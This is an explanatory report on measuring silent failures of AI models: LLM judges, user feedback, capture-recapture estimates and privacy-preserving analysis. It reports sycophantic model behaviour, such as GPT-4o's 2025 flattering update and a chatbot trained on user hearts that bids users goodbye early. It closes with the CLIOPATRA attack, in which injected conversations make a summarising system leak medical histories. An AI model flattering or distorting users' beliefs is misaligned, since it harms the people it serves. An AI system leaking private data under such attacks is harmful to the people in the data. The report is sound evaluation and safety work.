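*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that uses the classifier's labels for all the traffic and corrects them with a random sample that people have labelled. It doesn't require separate figures for recall and false alarms. In its simplest form,

estimated failure rate = flag rate in all traffic + (failures − flags in the sample) / sample size.

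If the classifier flags 20 of the 300 random conversations in which a reader found six failures, it overstates the number of failures in that sample by 14. Subtracting 14/300 from 6.5% gives an estimate of about 1.8%. Because the sample comes from the same week as the flags, the correction reflects how the classifier behaves on current traffic rather than on an old test set.

With a classifier this poor, however, the simple form makes the estimate less precise. Its margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the 300 human labels alone, because every false alarm in the sample shifts the estimate as much as a real failure would.

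A refined form lets the classifier count for less:

estimated failure rate = failure rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in sample),

where λ is a weight that the software calculates from the data. A weight of 1 gives the simple form, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. For the shop, the best weight is about 0.24, and the margin falls to 1.4 points. The scan of 100,000 conversations is then worth roughly as much as reading another 66. With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, it would be worth nearly another 300. A good classifier can therefore save a lot of reading, but the shop always needs some random human labels to find out whether it has one.

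### Checking a classifier against people's labels

To measure recall and false alarms fairly, a team needs conversations that had no influence on the classifier. Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and dividing them into three sets. Between 10% and 20% can go into the judge's prompt as examples. The team uses 40% to 45% to compare the judge's decisions with the human labels and improve the prompt, and keeps the rest for one final test. Each of the two larger sets should ideally contain 30 to 50 failures and as many good conversations.

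The final set matters because each round of improvement fits the judge more closely to the examples the team is looking at. After ten rounds, the judge may agree with people on nearly all of those examples and still do badly on new conversations, even if none of the examples appeared in its prompt.

Such a test is enough to identify a bad judge, but it gives only rough estimates for a good one. If a judge catches 40 of 50 failures, its true recall could be between 67% and 89%. A judge that wrongly flags none of 50 good conversations may still have a false-alarm rate of up to 6%, or almost 5,900 false alarms a week in the shop.

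The choice of failures can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. At a prevalence of 2%, someone would have to read about 2,500 random conversations to find 50 failures, so most teams search for them instead. If the shop finds its 50 by searching for "60 days", the test will measure how well the judge recognises that phrase. It will include no replies with "two months" or only a date, which are the ones the shop needs a judge for, rather than a keyword rule.

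### Counting the failures a classifier misses

A reviewer who read 200 flagged conversations would find about 49 real failures, enough to estimate the classifier's precision at 25%, plus or minus six percentage points.

Checking recall takes far more reading. The classifier leaves 93,500 conversations unflagged, and only 400 of them are failures. A reader who checked 200 of the unflagged conversations would find, on average,

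200 × 400 / 93,500 ≈ 0.86,

fewer than one. In 42% of such samples, the reader would find none at all and might conclude that the classifier misses nothing. But finding none in 200 is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, or 1,400 missed failures, which would put recall as low as 53%.

To find 20 of the missed failures, the reader would have to check about 4,700 unflagged conversations, which would take more than 230 hours. Even then, the estimate of recall would range from 72% to 87%. If the classifier gives scores, the reader can save time by reading more of the conversations just below the threshold and weighting the results, as in a stratified sample. This doesn't help find failures that the classifier scores as completely safe.

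The shop can also test the classifier on failures found another way. If payment records show 50 refunds that agents announced but never issued, and the classifier had flagged 40 of those conversations, its recall for that kind of failure is around 80%. That figure doesn't measure its recall for fabricated repair times, which leave no mark in the payment records.

### Judges of mobile agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger recent tests of LLM judges, uses 931 runs in which four agents attempted tasks in 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, with two to four people labelling each one. Pairs of annotators initially agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then tested six ways of presenting a run to a judge, each with five models.

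Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best combination in this grid, at 90.9%, was Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest design, which gives the judge the task, the list of actions and 48 small screenshots spaced evenly over the run. The two weakest designs came from an existing benchmark. One shows the judge only the final screen, and the other splits the task into smaller goals and checks each.

More evidence wasn't always better. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini scored 91.2% with 16 fairly clear screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very small ones. With only three screenshots, it scored 88.8% when it also saw the agent's reasoning and 87.1% when it didn't. But in Advani's work on false success, the best judge did better without the agent's closing message, so a team has to test which parts of a transcript help its own judge.

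The 91% accuracy was measured on a set of runs in which 47% were failures. Suppose a judge correctly labels 91% of failures and 91% of good conversations, and the shop uses it on traffic where 2% of conversations are failures. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 1,820 failures and raise 8,820 false alarms, so only 17% of the conversations it flagged would be failures (its precision). Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to performance in a live service unless the results also show how the errors divide between missed failures and false alarms.

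In the mobile study, the split between rejected successes and accepted failures depended heavily on the model used as the judge. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges had rejected. Often they had relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges had accepted. They had missed conditions in the request, such as a user's wish for the nearest car park, or accepted half-finished work.

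Qwen's kind of error, passing a failure, would be worse for a team looking for silent failures. The shop's readers would dismiss a false alarm after three minutes, but nobody would recheck a failure that the judge had passed. A judge with this weakness would also miss dropped constraints like the overlooked car park, which are one of the few kinds of misread request that are plain from the transcript.

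### Consistent judges and shared mistakes

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found that repeated runs of its judges agreed well, with a score of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet its baseline judge located only 138 of the 281 errors that people had labelled in agents' transcripts, or 49%. *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, by researchers at Amazon, tested three evaluation tools on fixed transcripts from two data analysis agents and found that 97% of configurations gave stable results. In a separate test on 72 cases, the tools differed in how well they detected known risks. The tool that examined the full transcript had the best balance of precision and recall.

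Running a judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but leaves the systematic ones. Using a different model as a second judge should help more if the two models make different mistakes.

In the mobile study, GPT-5-mini's judges almost unanimously accepted 18 failed runs, and Qwen's judges accepted 17 of them. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about three. Adding Qwen as a second judge would have caught one of the 18 failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared cases are ambiguous. But they also found that both models tended to accept a screen that looked right without verifying the answer on it, a weakness two models can share even when the case is clear. The overlap covers only the hardest runs, so it probably exaggerates how closely the two models agree in general.

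A model may also judge its own work too leniently. Husain and Shankar acknowledge research showing this bias, but think the same model can usually serve as both assistant and judge. They argue that the judge has a different and much narrower task, and that comparing its verdicts with human labels will show whether it does that task well. This is convincing when the judge checks whether a reply contradicts an attached policy, but less so when it checks the claim that limescale usually stops a particular kettle from heating. If the assistant learned that claim from its training text, a judge with the same training may well mark it correct, and so may a human labeller who doesn't repair kettles. A judge needs outside evidence for such claims, whichever model it runs on.

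### Finding failures without instructions

In most of the tests above, the judge is told what to look for. Vendors of several products say their software can find failures in a team's transcripts without that guidance. In July 2026, the consultancy Parlance Labs published *Do Automated Evals Work?*, which *AI Evals* lists as a comparison of such systems with human labels on 100 transcripts.

Husain referred back to that work in September, writing that Anthropic's plugin had found issues that other automatic approaches could not, including problems with formatting, voice agents and the handover of callers to human staff. Husain called it the strongest performance yet from a tool that looks for failures in one pass, but still preferred to work through the data step by step with an agent. The plugin had also listed possible failures and prompted the user to choose one before anybody had read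 a conversation, so the user could not tell whether the recommended choice was a real problem.

This was one trial on one assistant, and no one counted the failures the plugin missed. A set of 100 transcripts is also too small to test whether people or software can discover rare types of failure, because most of those types won't appear in it.

### What a week's scan costs

The cost of running an LLM judge depends on the number of input and output tokens. The kettle transcript is about 2,200 tokens long, and the definition of the failure and the current policy might add 800. At that size, judging 100,000 conversations takes about 300 million input tokens. If each verdict with a short reason takes 200 tokens, the judge also generates 20 million output tokens.

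Prices change often, so the table uses round figures close to the list prices of GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A team can substitute its supplier's current prices.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per million tokens read | $0.25 | $5 |
| Assumed price per million tokens written | $2 | $25 |
| One judge, 200 tokens per verdict | $115 | $2,000 |
| One judge that reasons first, 2,000 tokens per verdict | $475 | $6,500 |
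| Five judges for five types of failure, 200 tokens each | $575 | $10,000 |

Husain and Shankar suggest starting with a powerful model while developing the prompt, then trying cheaper ones and measuring how much accuracy they lose. A few extra percentage points of false alarms cost the shop more than running the small model. Paying someone $25 an hour to read the 6,500 flags would cost over $8,000 a week. A large model that cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save about $4,900 of that, more than twice its own cost.

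The shop can also use a cheap rule to select which conversations the judge reads. Langfuse's *AI Agent Evaluation*, a vendor's guide, recommends running code checks on every sampled transcript, running a judge on those that require an understanding of the text, and sending unclear cases to people, whose labels then help recalibrate the judge. About 12,000 of the shop's conversations mention a return, including all 2,000 with the outdated window. If the judge reads only these 12,000, the large model costs $240 instead of $2,000. With the same error rates, it catches 1,600 failures and raises only 500 false alarms, for a precision of 76%.

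The real gain may be smaller. The judge is most likely to wrongly flag correct replies about returns, such as those about the 60-day guarantee on refurbished machines, and least likely to flag conversations about delivery times. If all 4,900 false alarms came from conversations about returns, the filter would save money but leave precision at 25%. No keyword can identify the conversations in which the assistant invents a fact, since it can do that on any subject.

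Scanning only conversations with a bad outcome would also save money, but it would miss some problems in conversations that ended well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the logs of successful runs need analysis too, because a pass-or-fail score can hide shortcuts and even dangerous actions.

Agent transcripts are expensive to judge because they are long. The research run that generated almost 13 million tokens would cost about $65 for a large model to read once, and the model would have to read it in pieces. A team with thousands of such runs a week could afford to judge only a sample, or would have to give the judge a search tool and accept that the judge may not search the right part of a transcript.

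These figures don't include upkeep. Husain and Shankar expect every LLM judge to need more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, and they advise building one only for a failure that persists after the obvious fixes. The outdated return window doesn't meet that condition, because the shop can delete the old page in a minute. It can keep the keyword rule running in case another copy turns up.

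## User reports and user behaviour

A customer who acts on a wrong reply may notice the mistake long before the shop's staff or software detect it. For example, a customer returning a kettle learns that the reply was wrong when the warehouse refuses the parcel. Whether the shop also finds out depends on what the customer does next.

An *explicit report* is something a user deliberately sends about the quality of a reply, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint to the help desk or a feedback command. *Behaviour* is anything else a user does that may point to a failure, such as rephrasing a question, correcting the assistant or leaving. Behaviour is far more plentiful than explicit reports but harder to interpret. For example, users also leave when they are satisfied with the reply.

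### From a wrong reply to a report

For a report to arrive, the user has to notice the failure, care enough to act, find the channel and describe the problem clearly. Suppose 40% of the 2,000 customers who hear the wrong return window in a week later discover the mistake. Half of those care enough to complain, half of the remainder find the feedback form, and half of those who find it write something more useful than "bad answer". The shop then receives one usable report for every 20 failures:

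2,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100.

Of the steps that lead to a report, noticing the failure probably varies most from one failure to another. A customer who was told the wrong return window finds out when they try to return a parcel, but one who was wrongly told that limescale stopped their kettle heating may never learn otherwise. If only 4% of customers noticed the limescale error and one in eight of those reported it, 2,000 such failures would produce 10 reports. If 2,000 return window errors produced 100 reports, a team that ranked problems by number of reports would consider them ten times as important, although both failures are equally common. A more prominent feedback button wouldn't correct this, because it only helps people who have already noticed a problem.

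Studies find that users rarely give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%, and gave at least one rating in 2% of their conversations. If the shop's 2,000 misled customers gave ratings in 2% of conversations, the shop would hear from 40 of them, and some of those ratings would be positive because the customer hadn't yet discovered the mistake. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report an even lower rate for Meta's chatbot, where users put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

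Both figures include praise, and nobody knows how many of the unrated replies were wrong, so neither gives the share of failures that users report.

The design of the feedback channel also affects what users report. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed ChatGPT's feedback buttons. They argue that the buttons encourage quick, individual ratings and discourage discussion among users. Discussion can help reveal silent failures, because users who compare experiences may notice a pattern that none of them could establish alone, as some Claude Code users did in 2026.

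### What the next message reveals

Since ratings are rare, Nam and colleagues looked for opinions in the developers' ordinary messages. They had a language model rate the sentiment of every message after the first, assuming that a follow-up often expresses a view of the previous reply. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive, which together gave 13 times as many signals as the ratings. Pasted error messages often looked like anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to remove them before rating a message again.

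In a sample that two people also labelled, the software's labels matched theirs 75% of the time, and 85% of the time for negative messages. Negative conversations ran to about ten messages, compared with four for neutral ones. Developers who wrote more negative messages in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, sentiment reflects what the user thinks of a reply, so a user may be pleased with one that is subtly wrong, like the customer with the kettle who said thank you.

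A user's next message is most informative about a chatbot's reply when the user has a reason to comment on it. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that judged whether users were satisfied was about 75% accurate when it saw only the conversation up to the chatbot's reply, and about 95% accurate when it also saw the user's next message. However, the users in that data had to write feedback after a bad reply. On data from a deployed chatbot without that requirement, adding the next message raised the classifier's F1 score only from 65 to 71.

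In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled each user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback. The four kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the reply had left out. Praise was rare, and negative feedback was common in later messages. In 30 of the 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, the user's second message contained feedback.

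Other counts from the same collection are much lower. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one user message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations.

Part of the gap must come from definitions. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a user's request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback because the first plot lacked a label, but the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the label as a next step. Detection is another cause. In their test on whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 35.9% of the feedback that people had labelled, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were correct. With the earlier prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it found only 27.0%. Newer models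 probably do better, but a team that compares its feedback rate with a published one still needs to use the same definition.

The shop can also look at behaviour outside the chat. A customer who posts a kettle back on day 45 hasn't noticed any failure yet, so won't have complained. But if the warehouse records which late parcels came from people who had asked the assistant about returns, the shop can use those records to find wrong replies that ratings and follow-up messages would have missed.

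### Failures without a sign from the user

Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* is the largest study of how often users stay silent when a model fails. It covers 100,000 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, excluding immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests. Claude Opus 4.6 tagged 62,557 of them (63%) as containing a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted to the failure, and the other 9% contained both a failure the user noticed and one the user missed. Corrections, frustrated remarks and restated requests all counted as signs, so a user could signal a problem without explicitly complaining.

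Potts and Sudhof sort the failures that users didn't react to into seven main types. A conversation can belong to more than one.

| Type | What happens | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and without complaining | A customer gets half an answer about delivery and closes the chat |
| Silent mismatch | The reply plausibly serves a different goal | The customer with the broken kettle hears about the 30-day rule |
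| Confidence trap | The reply is wrong but confident, and the user accepts it | The customer believes in the Repair Charter |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | A question about a refund ends in advice on descaling |
| Death spiral | The model repeats itself despite corrections | The assistant recommends the same plastic kettle three times |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without saying so | The return window changes from 60 days to 30 mid-conversation |
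| Partial recovery | A correction repairs only part of the failure | The assistant fixes the price but not the delivery date |

The first three patterns were the most common, and each occurred more often than failures that users plainly noticed. Only ten conversations went into an eighth category for failures with no identifiable pattern. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. Mismatched goals were associated with creative writing, where users cannot check the output this way.

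The 79% figure overstates how often users choose to stay silent, because in 63% of the 100,000 conversations the user sent only one message and had no chance to react within the conversation. In longer conversations, 50% of failures came without a sign from the user, which is a better indication of what people do when they carry on talking. Short conversations don't fully explain the silence, since that share is still high and walkaways still appeared in more than 65% of cases.

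The labels also call for caution. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts and tagged failures directly, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.62. Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each transcript with up to 63 signals, such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI". Claude and GPT judged a short summary of those tags without seeing the transcript. Kappa rose to 0.84, and the researchers chose this method because they considered it clearly superior.

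Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because both annotators received the same summary and a mistake in it could lead both to the same wrong label. Agreement on the tags was lower, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for silent assumptions, compared with 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the model. The models agreed fairly well on how users reacted but much less well on whether the reply was wrong. These comparisons were between models, so they don't measure how often people who checked the facts would have agreed.

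Potts and Sudhof tested whether the results still apply by taking 2,000 conversations with a single user message and having newer models answer it. Two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. But some problems became more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of its replies, up from 17.2%.

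Part of this large fall may be due to the annotator, Claude Opus 4.6. It was far more capable than the models in the original conversations, which helped it find their mistakes. In the replay it judged models of about its own ability, including itself, and was probably more likely to miss the mistakes they made. The researchers also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, which follows from the design because no user read the new replies.

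The original rate of 41.7% is hard to reconcile with the main study. Users could react only in the longer conversations, so nearly all of the 13,189 failures with some reaction must come from those conversations. If half of the failures in longer conversations drew a reaction, those conversations contain about 26,400 failures. The remaining 36,200 or so of the 62,557 failures would then fall in the 63,000 one-message conversations, a rate of about 57%. The evidence that many failures draw no reaction is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular failure rate.

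### When users approve of a worse model

Failures can stay hidden when users don't report them, but users' approval can do more damage if a company trains its models on it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

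The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in a side-by-side test and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

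After the release, OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days before the problem became clear. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

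Users' ratings helped cause the problem, and their complaints later helped expose it. A rating records whether one reply pleased one person, and flattering replies often please people. The complaints came after many people had used the model long enough to see a pattern.

A later study suggests that the bias isn't limited to one release. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or dictating a message to a partner. Users gave conversations with such replies a thumbs-up more often than average.

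The results differed when there were signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief still got better ratings than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got much worse ratings and often contained expressions of regret. This is what one would expect if people mark down only the failures they notice. The evidence is limited because the raters selected themselves and the researchers couldn't know how the same people would have rated a better reply. *Who's in Charge?* also points out that the mix of ratings may change as models improve. If simple mistakes become rarer, fewer people will send ratings about them, and other problems will seem to grow.

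Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart, then used its predictions as a reward in training Meta's chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts got 28% more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%, because people often put a heart on a farewell. Sometimes it said goodbye to users who hadn't finished. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

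User behaviour can also mislead. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues optimised a chatbot for several signals from past conversations. Optimising for whether the user replied produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. Praise within a conversation can be misleading too, as Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised models for complying with harmful requests to encourage them to continue.

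### Estimating the total from two lists

User reports are too few and too biased to give a failure rate on their own, but they can help to estimate one in combination with another method. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For failures, the formula is

N = A × B / C,

where A is the number of failures that one method finds, B the number that another finds, and C the number that both find.

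Suppose the shop's classifier finds 1,600 failures in a week's conversations and users report 100, 80 of which the classifier also found. The classifier therefore caught 80% of the failures that users reported. If it also caught 80% of the failures they didn't report, there were 1,600 × 100 / 80 = 2,000 failures in total. The classifier and users together found 1,620 different failures, so about 380 were missed by both.

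If the overlap is 95 instead of 80, the same formula gives 1,600 × 100 / 95, or about 1,684 failures. By this estimate, both methods missed only about 79. The classifier caught 95% of what users reported, which may mean that it is better at finding failures, or that both methods find the same easy cases.

The shop's keyword rule catches the 1,600 wrong replies that contain "60 days" but misses all 400 that use "two months" or give only a date.

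| | "60 days" | "Two months" or a date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Found by the rule | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| User reports, if both kinds are equally easy to notice | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| User reports, if "60 days" is easier to notice | 95 | 5 | 100 |

If customers report both kinds equally often, the overlap is 80 and the estimate is correct, even though the rule misses all failures of one kind. But a customer who remembers "60 days" will see at once that it conflicts with the "30 days" on the warehouse's refusal slip, while one who remembers only a date may assume they misread the calendar. If this leads customers to report the first kind more often, the overlap rises to 95 and the estimate is 316 failures too low.

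More reports wouldn't correct this. With 100 reports and an overlap of 95, the 95% range for the total is about 1,640 to 1,800, which excludes the true figure. Ten times as many reports with the same bias would only narrow the range around the wrong number. An estimate from two methods that are both better at finding obvious failures is best treated as a minimum. It also leaves out failures that neither method can find, such as the false claim about limescale. The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly reported failures that the classifier tends to miss and the overlap was only 60, it would be 2,667.

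The lists must also count the same thing over the same period. The 1,600 must be confirmed failures, because using all 6,500 of the classifier's flags would inflate the total to 8,125. A complaint that arrives in June about a reply from 20 May belongs with the May conversations, so the shop needs a way to link each complaint to its transcript.

The estimate is reliable if at least one of the methods finds obvious and subtle failures equally often. Carefully reading a random sample of transcripts comes close to this, but 300 transcripts contain only about six of these failures, so a single one can change the estimate considerably. It would be 1,920 if the classifier caught five of the six and 2,400 if it caught four. The warehouse's record of late parcels may be a better second list. A customer who hears "two months" is about as likely to return a kettle late as one who hears "60 days", and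 the warehouse records the parcel whether or not the customer complains.

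## Privacy limits on reading conversations

Matching a late parcel to a transcript helps the shop find a wrong reply, but it also lets an employee read what a particular customer told the assistant. The kettle conversation contains little personal information beyond an address and a delivery date. Other customers might disclose far more when they ask the shop to hold a parcel during a hospital stay or hide a delivery from a violent partner. An agent's transcript can also contain whatever its tools returned, including emails and files.

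### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose the shop deletes names, addresses and order numbers from its transcripts but leaves in what each customer bought, the delivery date and the county. With 500 products, 300 delivery days a year and 50 counties, there are 7.5 million combinations. If 100,000 customers were spread evenly across them, the chance that a given customer shared all three details with anyone else would be about 1 in 75. Anyone who knew these details about a neighbour could almost certainly find the neighbour's conversation and read the rest.

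The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposes three tests for anonymous data in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data passes if no combination of details belongs to only one person, if nobody can match it to other data about the same person, and if it supports no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Data that fails a test may still count as anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the people in it. Long, detailed records are the hardest to anonymise, and most conversations are long and detailed. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper and faster.

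Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. Its internal figures show that it has six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

### Four kinds of exposure

| Exposure | Who or what receives the conversation | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
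| Storage | Anyone who later gains access to the log, such as a thief or a court | Last year's chats are still on a server |
| Reading | Staff or contractors | A reviewer recognises a neighbour |
| Processing by another model | The company that runs the model | The shop sends 100,000 transcripts to an LLM judge |
| Publication of summaries | Anyone who reads the summary | A report describes complaints from one small village |

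If the shop replaces its human readers with an LLM judge, fewer people will see the conversations, but a second company may hold copies of them.

### Protecting the conversations people read

The shop can read only the conversations of customers who agree to it. Anthropic, for example, has checked some automated labels by hand on conversations that users had opted in to share. But customers who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers opt in, and the assistant gives them the wrong return window in 1% of conversations, compared with 2.1% for everybody else. The opt-in sample would put the failure rate at 1% when the rate for all customers is about 2%, and a larger opt-in sample wouldn't correct the error.

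*Redaction* replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders, which can remove the evidence of a failure. Without the two dates in the kettle conversation, a reader couldn't see that the assistant had allowed 60 days. Moving every date in a transcript by the same random number of days would preserve the interval, but hide whether the customer ordered before or after the policy changed on 1 March. Before changing the dates, the shop's software could record which return window applied. Removing the order number would prevent a reader from looking for the toaster refund in the payment records.

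Limiting who can read conversations leaves the text intact. The shop can allow only a few trained people to read them, require a reason each time, and have somebody else check the record of who opened what. These steps take time, and similar controls slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 serving bugs.

Deleting transcripts early protects customers from later theft or disclosure, but some failures take weeks to emerge. On 20 May, the assistant told the customer with the kettle that they had until 8 June to return it. If the warehouse refuses the parcel on 12 June, 23 days later, a shop that deletes transcripts after 14 days can no longer check what the assistant said. The shop could keep a classifier's labels and delete only the text, but then it couldn't search old conversations for a type of failure it discovered later.

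### Labels without a human reader

For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to sort a sample of conversations. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers read none of the messages.

Software first removed personal information, and a model then labelled the messages. According to forklightning, a co-author's newsletter, the model was GPT-5 and the labels included the topic and the user's intent and level of satisfaction. The researchers also used a "data clean room", a secure system that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University.

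The researchers checked the labels on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people barely agreed on the quality of the interaction in 149 of these chats, with a kappa of 0.13. Interaction quality is the label that comes closest to detecting a silent failure. The shop's question about the return window has a much clearer answer, so an automatic label for it would be easier to check.

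### Summaries of groups

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, uses clustering, so it doesn't need a list of failures in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A model summarises each conversation without private details. Clio clusters the summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private details.

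Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no group with private information.

These results are less reassuring for a team looking for silent failures, because the accuracy tests concerned the subject of a conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state were not validated. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. Claude's descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, so a correct answer that lacks a caveat may end up in a group labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore recommends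 fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and groups like Clio's for understanding what each category contains.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. It withheld all the results of one question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading.

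### What a minimum group size hides

If a tool analyses n conversations and discards groups smaller than m, a failure has to occur in at least m/n of the conversations to appear as a group of its own:

| Conversations analysed | Minimum of 50 | Minimum of 100 | Minimum of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 250,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Suppose the shop's assistant announces 40 refunds a week that customers never receive. Even if the shop analyses all 100,000 conversations, those 40 cases fall below the lowest minimum in the table. Four weeks of conversations would contain 160 cases, enough to pass a minimum of 100, but the shop would have to keep transcripts for longer. Waiting also wouldn't help find a fault that lasted only a few days.

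The table also assumes that all cases of a failure form a group of their own. Clustering usually sorts conversations by subject, so the wrong replies about the return window would probably end up in a large group about returns, whose title wouldn't mention the failure. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to release, which can put unrelated activities under one description.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but possibly serious behaviour. Other published statistics have similar gaps. For example, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of figures on ChatGPT use, leaves out countries with too little data.

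A minimum group size doesn't always hide a small group. Anthropic gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium. If the only other category is high, the remaining conversation must be in it. Anthropic counts this as a privacy violation only if it leads to something worse, such as revealing a sensitive fact about an identifiable person.

### Attacks on summaries

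Instructions to leave out private details can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to the data. The targets were artificial medical chats, mixed in with real ones from WildChat. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and almost everything they extracted was correct. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Clio's automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

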